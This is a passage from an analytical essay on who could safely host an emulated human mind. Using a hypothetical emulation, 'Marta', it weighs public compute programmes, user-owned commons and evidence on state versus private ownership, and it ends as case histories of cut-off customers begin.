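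Ending an allocation does little harm to most projects. If a climate model stops halfway, the team can resume it from a saved file on another machine a year later, losing only time. Marta could resume too, if somebody had kept her file. But NAIRR applicants request storage and processor time in the same proposal, so when the allocation ended, she might lose both the storage for her file and the machines that ran her.

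Having to renew every year is a serious risk even when the committee is friendly. If each renewal independently had a 99% chance of success (an invented figure), Marta would have only a 74% chance of getting through 30 of them. Researchers face much worse odds, but they lose only a project when they are refused.

Defenders of time limits can reply that the limits make the programmes public. Processors are scarce, and a fixed term prevents the first users from keeping them, lets a small college compete with a famous laboratory, and gives reviewers a regular chance to stop waste. This is a good argument both for limiting research allocations and for keeping emulations out of the same queue. No later applicant could use a processor promised to Marta for life, so the committee would always have a reason to regret admitting her.

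Governments run some computing services indefinitely. A national weather service has a legal duty to produce forecasts and does not need a panel's approval each year to continue. When its supercomputer wears out, the government replaces it. Davies and Vipra mention weather forecasting and national security among the earliest uses of public computing, and both are closer than NAIRR to what Marta needs. A host on this model would have a duty to run its residents and a budget for doing so. The comparison is limited because the public notices immediately when forecasts stop, but few people might notice if Marta stopped running.

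### What companies can still refuse

Each of these programmes depends on private companies, and the danger to a resident depends on how quickly a company could withdraw what it provides. Donated cloud time is the least secure. In slides from January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause" in NAIRR, while IBM, Microsoft and a smaller provider, Voltage Park, were still offering theirs. They gave no reason, and the pause may affect only new applicants. But a company that can refuse new users can presumably also decline to renew access for existing ones.

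Companies also help decide who gets NAIRR resources, since every organisation that supplies them has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask for the application to be hidden from the other suppliers. Someone like Marta would need that protection, because several large companies would otherwise learn from her application that she existed, where she was running and when her computing time would run out. Public operators also screen requests. In ACCESS, NSF's older sharing programme, staff at each site approve requests to use its machines.

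A cloud company cannot switch off a machine that a university or EuroHPC owns, but chip suppliers still have a slower influence over it. All of NAIRR's publicly funded H100-class processors come from Nvidia, and so do the 24,000 in JUPITER, the German machine that Interface ranks as the most powerful in the AI Factories network. Davies and Vipra point out that these chips need Nvidia's own software, CUDA. Many governments also rely on hardware companies to train their staff, and the companies could exploit this dependence. A government that insists on buying AI-specific hardware has fewer possible sellers and a weaker bargaining position.

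For a research centre, this mostly means paying too much. A permanent host would also need replacements. According to EuroHPC's guidance, owners typically write off such equipment over five years. On that schedule, Marta's host would need six sets of 20,000 processors in 30 years. Every five years, Nvidia could raise its prices, sell its stock to somebody else or drop support for the old chips, though it could not stop her emulation at will.

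The supplier's government can also limit who gets the chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nagar and Eaves think the restrictions may be causing shortages there despite large state programmes. European hosts are in a much better position than Chinese ones, but they too would be running people on chips whose export a foreign government could block. The guidance on gigafactories limits which foreign companies can join a consortium, but the consortium would still depend on a foreign company that only sells it chips.

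Davies and Vipra based their study on documents, two round tables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, including staff of NSF, the Department of Energy and EuroHPC. The study identifies ways in which suppliers could gain influence, but it does not measure how often they have used that influence against the public interest.

They recommend that independent bodies allocate the resources, with members from universities, civil society, and companies large and small. They also suggest waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, and equipment built to open standards. Open standards would help Marta most. Davies and Vipra report that the Department of Energy has moved its scientific software smoothly through several generations of hardware because programmers wrote it to be portable. If Marta's software ran equally well on another manufacturer's chips, her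 host could change suppliers, and she could more easily change hosts.

Supporters of the programmes see the companies' involvement as a strength. NSF argues that by combining federal research money with the newest private tools, NAIRR achieves more than a company or an agency could alone. The pilot's budget partly supports this, since private partners supplied nearly three-quarters of the $110 million, although companies may overvalue their own donations. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill, told the Science Committee that without a shared resource, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies". Nagar and Eaves, who want much more public computing, complain mainly that the programmes are too small.

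On chips, the defenders reply that there are few alternatives to the existing suppliers. Davies and Vipra agree that most countries have almost no chance of making their own advanced chips in the short to medium term. Buying from a company also doesn't give it control over how its products are used. Public hospitals buy scanners from private manufacturers, and those manufacturers don't choose the patients. But Nvidia sometimes funds projects as well as selling to them. NSF is putting $75 million into a project to build open AI models for science, and Nvidia is putting in $77 million. A supplier that pays for about half of a project can expect some attention to its wishes, even if it never makes a demand.

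These replies are convincing for research projects, which can wait, move or start again. They are weaker for a resident, because private money tends to bring private control over the machines, and private money matters most at the largest sites. The biggest group of H100-class chips among NAIRR's publicly funded machines could supply about 3% of the compute one emulation needs. JUPITER, which is publicly owned, could perhaps run one emulation if all its other users left. The gigafactories could run five each, but companies will operate them and the public share will last five years. The main exceptions are the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, such as El Capitan, which are big enough and fully public. El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted to house Marta there would first have to persuade the government to give up some of that work.

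## Field studies of commons: hardware owned by its users

The researchers who use NAIRR and EuroHPC do not own the machines or write the rules for sharing them. Farmers who share a canal and fishers who share a bay often write their own rules, although many economists long expected such arrangements to fail. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains from adding another animal but all the herders share the damage, so they ruin the grass. If shared property always ended that way, emulations could not safely own their hardware together and would have to rely on a company or a government.

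### What Ostrom found

*Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), Ostrom's Nobel lecture, describes decades of checking this story against real commons. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Eleven of the fishing groups had no organisation, but the other 33 had their own rules about who could fish and where. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of those (72%) performed well. Governments ran 12. The lecture gives their success rate as 40% but also reports seven successes, which would be 58%, and both figures are below the farmers' rate. In a later comparison of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair.

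Experiments helped to explain why. Eight players each chose how much to take from a shared resource. They overused it badly when they could not communicate, and did much better once they could talk, even though nobody enforced their promises. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. In a similar game in Colombia, researchers imposed a sensible limit on some villagers, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection. Those villagers took more than others who had no limit but could talk to each other.

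The results for forests were less clear. Across 163 forests, officially protected government forests were no denser than the rest, but a study of 178 groups of forest users found denser forests where users did more monitoring. Ostrom concluded that the type of owner matters less than whether the rules suit the place and whether users think them fair. So transferring Marta's machines from a company to a ministry, or to Marta herself, may achieve little unless the rules change too.

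### Eight principles and their record

Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere. Her team catalogued 27 kinds of rule about who may join and 112 about who may take what, but the rules that worked differed from place to place. She instead identified eight general principles that long-lasting commons tended to share and failed ones lacked. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles on 77 published cases and split three of them in two.

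| Principle | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Everyone knows where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Members benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
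| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

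These are correlations, and most of the case studies lacked information on some of the principles. Researchers who admired a commons may also have been quicker to notice its good rules. The bigger problem for emulations is that Cox and colleagues counted a case as successful if the group looked after its resource over the long term. By that definition, a village that saved its forest by driving out one family would be a success, and so would a well-kept cluster that had deleted Marta, although it would not be a success for her.

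### A cluster with five members

Suppose Marta and four other emulations own a site with 100,000 H100s, just enough to run all five. Ostrom's first principle is easy to satisfy, because anyone can count the chips and list the members. The list has to include members who are switched off, or the others could end Marta's membership by switching her off.

The second principle is easy to apply to members' use of the chips but hard to apply to payment. Each member fills about 20,000 chips, so nobody can quietly take more. If 10,000 chips failed, the site could run only four members at a time, and each could sit out one day in five. The acequias of New Mexico, irrigation communities that Cox and colleagues describe, have a similar rule. In good years, members receive water in proportion to the land they own, which also sets how much upkeep they owe. In a drought, the rule changes so that everyone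 gets enough to survive. But acequia members can do their share of the upkeep, while Marta would need a patron to pay for hers.

Voting, the third principle, has the same problem with copies as a national election. If every mind had a vote, Marta could make five copies that took turns on her own chips, and she would control six of the ten votes. Giving one vote to each 20,000-chip place would prevent that, but a rich member could then buy more places. Making copies share their original's vote, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests for elections, seems safest while places are scarce, though it becomes unfair to copies that have lived apart for decades. Three members of a group of five can also outvote the other two, so a majority must not be able to take away anyone's right to keep running. This limits the self-government that makes a commons attractive.

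Monitoring works best when it is a by-product of ordinary use. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking what. A cluster could publish a log of every time an emulation is started, stopped or copied. But a meter that counts busy chips can't show whether a technician is reading an emulation's memories, and emulations can't walk into the machine room to look. They would need human staff to do that, and it matters who pays the staff. In one forest in Nepal, villagers paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study people were starting to cut too much wood.

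Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, needs the most rewriting. Penalties in lasting commons start very low, and Ostrom found no commons that used the "grim trigger" of game theory, in which one offence ends cooperation for good. On a cluster, the obvious penalty is suspension, which is already severe. A suspended emulation cannot dispute her penalty, whereas a farmer who loses a turn at the canal can still argue with the neighbours. Slowing her down is milder, though it frees no chips for anyone else. A workable scale might begin with a warning and a fine, then take away her vote on new members, and finally transfer her to another host that has already agreed to take her. But a member who knows that nobody may switch her off could stop paying, and each of the other four would have to pay a quarter more.

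The sixth principle covers disputes. A dispute would have to be settled before anyone stopped a member from running, and an outside court might be the best place to settle it. The acequias, for example, still share water under agreements that territorial courts approved more than 100 years ago.

The seventh principle depends on the state, which would first have to let emulations own property. The eighth suggests a federation of sites that keep spare places for one another's members. This arrangement would help only if each site were big enough to run a whole emulation.

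Marta's share should also be impossible to sell. Ostrom points out that property is a bundle of separate rights: to enter, to take, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Many communities have managed a resource well without the right to sell it. If Marta had only the other four rights, nobody could threaten her into signing her share away.

All this protects only the members of a commons. Fishing villages often succeed by keeping outsiders off their water, and five emulations with five places would have good reason to refuse a sixth. A commons could host Marta very well and still leave a public host to take everyone the commons turned away.

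### Why computing is the hardest layer to share

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to five layers of AI: data, computing, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Garrido-Merchán argues that computing is the hardest to hold in common. Two users cannot have the same processor at the same moment, whereas anyone can copy a dataset without taking it from its owner. Computing is also easy to detect, measure and withhold, and a few companies control the manufacture of advanced chips. Exclusion is therefore the default, and a group that wants to share computing has to set up an exception and defend it.

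Hardware owned by its users presents the reverse of the problem Ostrom studied. Fishers struggle to keep strangers out of a bay, and many of their rules are meant to prevent overuse. A cluster has a locked door and a login screen, so the danger is that whoever controls them shuts somebody out. Ostrom's principles still help against this danger, especially the ones about voting and about whom the monitors answer to, but most of the field evidence for them comes from resources that are hard to close off.

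Garrido-Merchán classes NAIRR as a "state-anchored quasi-commons". NAIRR pools machines and monitors their use well, but administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets. EuroHPC comes closest to Ostrom's eighth principle, with national centres inside a European body, but its users govern it about as little as NAIRR's do. He suggests an elected allocation board or a council of the institutions that use the machines. Either would give laboratories a say, but Marta would benefit only if she counted as a user. Even then, her one vote among hundreds of research groups would not stop them from reassigning her chips.

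He also warns that a group which shares only one layer can lose it through another. Marta's commons might own its chips and still depend on one electricity company, or on software that only the chip maker can update. He argues that lasting commons combine several layers. That is plausible, but he bases it on his own qualitative ratings of AI projects that are mostly less than ten years old, whereas some of the commons Ostrom studied have lasted for centuries.

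Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, calls NAIRR and the European AI Factories "public-compute cooperatives", although their users neither own nor run them. His main point, that sharing machines moves the gatekeeper's power from investors to whoever designs the allocation rules, also applies to real cooperatives. In a cooperative of emulations, the first few members would design those rules.

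### Folding@home: a million machines and no cluster

Volunteers have already assembled as much raw computing power as an emulation might need. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, sends small pieces of work to people's home computers. When it turned to the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020). The paper conservatively puts the project's peak at 1.01 × 10^18 operations a second, five times the peak of the fastest supercomputer of the day. That is equal to about 15,000 H100s. HotHardware's *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research* reported the project's own, less cautious figure of 2.4 × 10^18.

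The volunteers' machines could not have run Marta, whose chips have to stay synchronized. The project's scientists divide each problem into independent pieces, and a volunteer's machine contacts the servers only when it starts a piece and when it finishes, tens of minutes to a few days later. Marta runs in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. If each step took even ten minutes to compute, one second of her life would take 69 days to run.

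Volunteers also leave. In 2006, *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* put the average lifetime of a participating computer at 91 days, counting a machine as new whenever its owner reset the software. At that rate, an emulation spread over 20,000 home computers would lose one about every seven minutes, along with the part of her brain it held. As enthusiasm faded, Folding@home's capacity fell to about 2.5 × 10^16 operations a second by the end of October 2025, roughly 1% of the higher 2020 figure and equal to fewer than 400 H100s.

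The project is not really a commons either. Many independent people own the machines, but *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) notes that the network has a central point of control. The scientists choose the work, and a volunteer's only power is to switch off their machine. No outside funder can veto the whole network, but Marta would depend on each volunteer separately choosing to keep a machine on.

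### Communities on borrowed supercomputers

Some self-organised groups have run tightly linked jobs, but on machines they didn't own. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes three that built AI models in the open. BigScience trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. LAION used public machines in Germany and Italy, and EleutherAI worked with LAION and others on Summit in the United States. Summit routinely ran single calculations on thousands of graphics processors, so these groups had access to the right kind of hardware for an emulation, though not enough of it.

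They governed their own projects, while the public centres kept the power to grant or refuse time. That suited them because a trained model is a file, so once BLOOM was finished, BigScience could publish it and no longer needed Jean Zay. An emulation needs hardware for as long as it runs. Tan and colleagues point out that a published model does nothing until somebody pays for the chips to run it, and the same is true of Marta's file. They conclude that open projects need lasting public infrastructure for both training and running models. They also report that European groups, each building a model for its own language, divided the available public computing so finely that none had enough for a leading model. Emulations could make the same mistake if each insisted on a separate commons.

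### Borrowing to own

Rural electric cooperatives in the United States are a better precedent for ownership. From the 1930s, federal loans allowed farmers to build power lines that private companies had thought unprofitable, and the customers still own many of those networks. The cooperatives show that users can own infrastructure far too expensive for any one of them, but not whether users could run a giant computer. In many cooperatives, few members vote for the board. Five emulations whose lives depended on the result would presumably all vote, provided they were running during the election.

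The loans are harder to copy. A power line lasts for decades, so a cooperative can repay its loan slowly from customers' bills. Chips for five emulations would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion and need replacing after about five years. Each of the five members would have to repay $100 million to $140 million a year, before interest and electricity, then borrow again to replace the chips. A public lender could make that possible, but it would want a say in large decisions and a claim on the machines if payments stopped. If Marta's lender could repossess the chips, she would own her hardware only as long as the government was willing to refinance it.

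## Statistical studies: what state and private owners did in banks, media, networks and care homes

A government that lent Marta's commons the money for its chips would be acting as a state-owned bank. State-owned banks exist all over the world, so economists can compare them with private ones and check whether politicians use them for their own ends. Other researchers have compared the owners of broadcasters, internet providers, nursing homes and prisons. Some of these businesses have customers who depend on the owner and cannot easily leave, though none of them hosts minds.

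### Government banks and growth

The best-known evidence against state owners comes from *Government Ownership of Banks* (2002). La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer measured the government's share of the ten largest banks in each of 92 countries. The average was 59% in 1970 and still 42% in 1995, after many privatisations. They then compared ownership in 1970 with the growth of income per person between 1960 and 1995. Where the state's share was ten percentage points higher, income grew 0.23 percentage points a year more slowly. Over 25 years, that would leave a country nearly 6% poorer than it would otherwise have been.

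The estimate falls to between 0.14 and 0.18 points once La Porta and colleagues control for schooling and the initial size of the financial system, and to about 0.13 once they control for other kinds of government interference. In some of those last regressions it is no longer statistically significant. Countries with more state banks saved and invested about as much as others, but their productivity grew more slowly, as one would expect if the banks were lending to badly chosen projects.

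At a given level of income, less democratic countries also had more state banks. La Porta and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want banks so they can hand out favours, and want them less when voters are watching. But a bad government might own banks and slow growth in other ways, and they accept that their results do not prove causation.

They also concluded, correctly, that the harm was no weaker in poor countries. But Körner and Schnabel (2010), in *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, found that the original estimate was twice as large among countries with below-average financial development as in the whole sample, and close to zero among the rest. When Körner and Schnabel let the effect vary with each country's circumstances, ten more percentage points of state ownership went with growth 0.12 percentage points slower where the financial system was hardly developed.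 The harm faded as the financial system developed, and the effect may even have turned positive. Effective controls on politicians gave similar protection, so a country seems to have needed either those controls or a developed financial system, but not both.

The largest and most recent dataset is more favorable to state banks. *Bank ownership around the world* (Panizza 2024) covered more than 6,500 banks in 181 countries from 1995 to 2020 and found no robust link between state ownership and growth. *State-owned commercial banks* (Panizza 2023) found that banking crises predict more state ownership, but state ownership does not predict crises. Governments often take over failed banks, so some of the association between state banks and poor outcomes is a result of rescues.

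Borrowers had stopped repaying 9.4% of state banks' loans, compared with 6.5% for all banks. This is hard to interpret, because a bad loan may be a favour to a minister's friend or a chance for somebody whom private banks had turned away. Much of the purpose of a public host is to take people whom companies refuse, and a critic could easily present this as waste.

State banks also kept credit steadier when the domestic economy changed. However, Panizza found that they were better at restraining lending in a boom than at sustaining it in a slump, when Marta, whose life depends on a budget, would need the money.

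### Lending in election years

Growth rates are only indirect evidence of what particular politicians did. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, instead studied lending in election years, when politicians most need favours. He collected the accounts of the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000 (slightly fewer in two small countries), and counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. He then compared the election-year change in lending at state banks with the change at private banks in the same country. This comparison removes the effects of booms that lift every bank and of any permanent differences between the two kinds of bank.

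In the 19 emerging markets, state banks' lending rose relative to private banks' lending in election years by 5.5% of the bank's total assets, which Dinç puts at about 11% of a state bank's loans. There was no such gap in the years just before and after an election, or in election years in the 17 developed economies.

Over half of the gap comes from the private banks. In the same regression, their lending fell by 3.1% of assets in election years, so lending at state banks rose by only about 2.4%. Private bankers may have been nervous about who would win, but they did not make up for the drop by lending more the year after.

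The result also depends somewhat on which banks are in the sample. When Dinç replaced banks that had merged or closed, or used equal numbers of state and private banks, the gap fell to about 4% of assets. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, which is too often for most economists to call the result statistically significant. Among banks that survived the whole period, the gap was 7.1%. Overall, the study is fairly good evidence that politicians influenced state banks, but its 11% figure is rough.

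Dinç had no data on individual loans, so he could not tell whether the money went to supporters. *Elections and economic cycles* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) gives a hint that it does in Turkey. State banks' lending to companies there followed contrasting cycles in provinces with different political loyalties, although local government budgets had no election cycle. An auditor who checked only the official budget would have missed the lending pattern. A public host's allocations could escape notice in the same way if they did not appear in the budget, so its accounts should list every place it gives or refuses.

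A bank can also do favours without taking anything from its other customers, at least at first, by lending more in total. A host with five places could do one person a favour only by making another leave.

Politics affected private banks too. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. If a private host were quietly going bankrupt, a government might similarly delay the news until after an election, leaving Marta's friends less time to find her another host.

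### Broadcasters

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) traced the owners of the largest media firms in 97 countries. Governments or private families owned nearly all of them, and governments owned a larger share of broadcasting than of the press. A 2001 draft of the paper reported that countries with more state ownership of the media generally had less press freedom, fewer political and economic rights, and worse health and education.

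This is weaker evidence about ownership than the bank studies. It compares whole countries, and a ruler who jails journalists will probably also want to control television. State ownership could therefore be a symptom of repression that would continue after a sale, so the comparison doesn't show that selling a state broadcaster would improve children's health.

Media ownership matters to Marta mainly because it affects who would hear about her. If the government that ran her also owned the main television channel, viewers might never learn that she had stopped.

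### Internet shutdowns

Internet providers are more like hosts, because a provider can cut a customer off entirely and a government can order it to. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) examined 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments blocked or seriously disrupted the internet around ten of them. For each election, they recorded whether the state owned a majority of at least one provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government used violence. Freyburg and Garbe searched for combinations of these conditions that always went with a shutdown.

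Freyburg and Garbe found that every autocracy that owned a majority of some internet provider shut down the internet, whether or not the election was violent. Shutdowns also occurred at every violent election where the state had no such provider. Freyburg and Garbe emphasise the role of ownership, but in a simple count of the elections in their data, ownership matters much less than the type of government.

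| Elections with a shutdown | State owns a majority of at least one provider | State owns no majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Democracies | 0 of 14 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 22 |
| All | 6 of 20 | 4 of 13 | 10 of 33 |

Shutdowns accompanied 30% of elections where the state owned a provider and 31% where it did not. They accompanied 82% of elections in autocracies and 5% in democracies. The only democracy with a shutdown was Gabon, which Freedom House, an organisation that rates political rights, classed as not free. State ownership may make shutdowns easier for autocrats, since they occurred in all six autocracies that had it, but they also occurred in three of the five that did not.

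The numbers are small, and the method does not estimate how likely such a pattern is to arise by chance. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, so it isn't very surprising that some of them fit 33 cases perfectly. The tables also label countries inconsistently. One lists a shutdown in Ghana, whose president had publicly ruled one out. The totals match, though, so the counts above are probably right even if some labels are wrong.

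Private providers complied for several reasons. The Republic of Congo had only three, two of them subsidiaries of Indian and South African companies that wanted to expand in Africa. The third belonged to a Congolese investor whose family reportedly had close ties to the president's circle. In Uganda, the major providers obeyed the order to block social media, but a smaller one, owned mostly by British and Dutch companies, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies based in established democracies have more to lose at home by helping a repressive government. One case is weak evidence, but if they are right, a foreign owner would protect Marta much as a host abroad would.

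Democracy has not always prevented shutdowns since then. Creamer Media's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026) counts five politically motivated shutdowns within three years in Senegal, a country with a long record of competitive elections.

### Private owners whose customers cannot leave

Researchers who study private owners usually look for neglect, which the incomplete-contracts model predicts when a contract does not cover every aspect of quality. Nursing homes are a good place to look because many residents are too frail to compare homes or move, and some cannot describe what happens to them.

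In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied American care homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The homes attracted healthier patients after the purchase, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. The researchers instead used patients' distance from the homes to estimate the effect of ownership. People tend to choose a nearby home, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill they are. Among short-stay patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about 11%. The homes also employed fewer nurses and met fewer care standards.

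This is a large effect on the worst possible outcome, and the method is much better than a comparison between countries. But most American nursing homes are run for profit, so Gupta and colleagues mainly compared one kind of private owner with others, rather than private homes with public ones. The estimate also applies to short-stay patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Long-term residents, who are more like Marta, might do better or worse.

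For Marta, a change of owner is as worrying as the type of owner. She might choose a company because she trusted its founder, who might sell it five years later to a fund that had borrowed heavily to buy it. Nursing-home residents can at least read about such a sale in the newspaper, but if Marta were switched off at the time, she would wake up as a customer of people she had never heard of.

Mukherjee compared private and public prisons in Mississippi in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (2021). The number of private prison beds there changed abruptly several times, which altered prisoners' chances of going to a private prison for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Those who went to one served about 90 days longer, or 4.8% of the average sentence. They were also more likely to receive conduct violations, which can delay release. The extra days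 cost about half of what the state had hoped to save and had no apparent effect on reoffending.

The state paid these companies a daily fee for each occupied bed, so they earned more when a prisoner stayed longer. Mukherjee's evidence comes from one state and cannot prove that guards wrote up violations to earn the fee. The guards may instead have been stricter, or worse at keeping order. But the result is what one would expect if the companies responded to the fee.

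A daily fee would help an emulation by giving her host a reason to keep her running, but it would also give the host a reason to obstruct her departure. If Marta asked to move and her host delayed the transfer for 90 days, citing technical difficulties, it would collect another $146 million at November's chip prices. A fixed yearly fee would remove that incentive, but the host would then save money every day she was switched off. A safer contract would pay the host for the hours she ran and penalize it for each day it delayed a transfer.

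### Private operators that did as well or better

Other studies of care homes reached different conclusions. *Privatization and Quality* (2016), by Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, examined Swedish elderly care between 1990 and 2009. It compared changes in death rates between municipalities that opened their services to private providers and those that did not. Death rates improved where private providers came in. Municipalities still paid for the care, and private companies had to compete for the work.

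The Swedish result concerns competition as much as ownership, because both changed at the same time. It also covers a whole municipality's care, including homes that stayed public and may have improved under pressure. It is therefore some evidence for a public option that operates alongside private hosts, but little evidence about what happens when a government hands a single site to a single company.

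Water is a harder test for private owners because a household has only one set of pipes and can't switch suppliers. In Argentina in the 1990s, about 30% of municipalities privatised their water supply. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) found that child deaths fell by 8% in those areas, and by 26% in the poorest ones. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, but deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, which makes it more likely that the water was responsible.

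The customers did better with a private monopoly, even though they could not leave. One reason may be that a government can put the most important improvements into a contract and check them by counting connected households and testing the water. Another may be that the public companies had been doing badly and had plenty of room to improve. A government that ran Marta's site on ageing chips and an unreliable power supply might also help her by bringing in a private company, as long as her needs were as easy to measure as clean water.

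Knutsson and Tyrefors tested that condition in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (2022), using ambulances in Stockholm. Patients there get a public or private ambulance almost at random, depending on which is available nearby. The private ambulances cost less and reached patients faster, but their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years. The contract covered response time but not survival. Private firms appear to have saved money by employing less qualified staff.

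This is the cleanest comparison of public and private operators among these studies. The effect on deaths is small, but the pattern suggests that with a private host, Marta should worry more about the technicians' skill than about her speed or her backups.

### Different tests for different owners

Comparing the bank studies with the nursing-home studies cannot show which kind of owner is worse, because researchers have tested state owners mainly for political misuse and private owners mainly for neglect. None of the studies of banks, broadcasters or networks measured how well state employees looked after a helpless person, and the nursing-home and prison studies did not test whether private operators helped a government punish its critics. A lack of evidence that one kind of owner commits a particular abuse may therefore mean only that nobody has looked for it.

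The evidence of political misuse is strongest in poor countries, emerging markets and autocracies, while the evidence of neglect comes from the United States and Sweden, which have working courts and inspectors. Some of the apparent difference between state and private owners may therefore be due to differences between countries.

Political misuse seems to depend on weak institutions. State banks were associated with slower growth only where finance and political controls were both poor. Election-year increases in lending appeared only in emerging markets, and network shutdowns happened almost only in autocracies. But when Dinç tested measures of institutional quality, they did not explain the election effect. He suggests that his method may have missed political lending in rich countries, partly because local governments own many of the state banks there and care more about local elections.

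Neglect depends less on weak courts. American nursing homes face inspections, lawsuits and local competitors, yet private equity ownership still raised their death rate. Competition probably matters more. Private provision did well in Sweden's elderly care, where companies had to compete, and badly in Mississippi's prisons, where inmates had no choice. Argentina's private water companies did well without competition, perhaps because their work was easy to check.

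In a country with strong courts and free elections, then, neglect by a private host is a better-documented danger than political misuse. Under an autocrat, political misuse is the better-documented danger, but moving to a local private host would protect Marta only modestly.

### How closely each sector resembles hosting

Each study's relevance to Marta's case also depends on how closely its customers resemble her in how much they rely on the provider, how hard it is for them to leave, and how hard it would be for outsiders to see harm. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, and "high" means that a sector is much like hosting in that respect.

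| Sector | Dependence on the provider | Difficulty of leaving | Difficulty of seeing harm | Overall likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Broadcasters and newspapers | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Internet providers | Medium | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Water | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ambulances | High, but brief | High | High | Medium |
| Nursing homes | High | Medium to high | High | High |
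| Prisons | High | High | Medium to high | High |

A company that cannot get a loan can usually try another bank, and if the company fails, its owners survive. The only important similarity between banks and hosts is that outsiders cannot easily tell why a bank approved a loan, and would have the same trouble telling why a committee admitted an emulation. Internet shutdowns harm millions of people, but people notice them at once, whereas a host that stopped running Marta could hide it by telling her friends and clients that she was undergoing maintenance.

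Nursing homes and prisons are much closer to hosting emulated minds, because their residents depend on the owner every hour of the day and the owner controls most of what visitors see. But a prisoner has a release date. Researchers also had something to count, because relatives can look at a resident's bruises and doctors record deaths. A host could mistreat Marta for years without leaving any of the records these studies rely on.

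This makes the evidence lopsided. The evidence from the sectors most like hosting is mostly about private owners, while the statistics on political misuse by states come from sectors whose customers could survive without the service. A better test of a public host would compare state-run and private institutions that hold people a government dislikes, such as prisons with political prisoners or psychiatric hospitals with dissidents. But the governments most likely to abuse such people are the least likely to publish the data.

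## Case histories: when companies and governments cut off computing

Eight disputes between 2010 and 2026 give more detail than averages across banks and nursing homes about how a single customer is cut off, including who acted, what reason they gave, how much warning the customer had and whether a court could undo the decision. None involved an emulation, and all are well known because somebody objected. Nobody has counted how often the same companies and governments left a controversial customer alone, so the cases can show what might happen to Marta but not how likely it is.

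### Companies that removed a customer

In late November 2010, attackers knocked out WikiLeaks's servers in Sweden while it was publishing secret US State Department documents. WikiLeaks moved its data to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon removed it later the same week, according to CRN's *Amazon 'Ousts' WikiLeaks From Cloud Computing Service*. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had contacted Amazon about WikiLeaks between the move and the removal. He called on every other company hosting the site to drop it immediately, according to the committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*.

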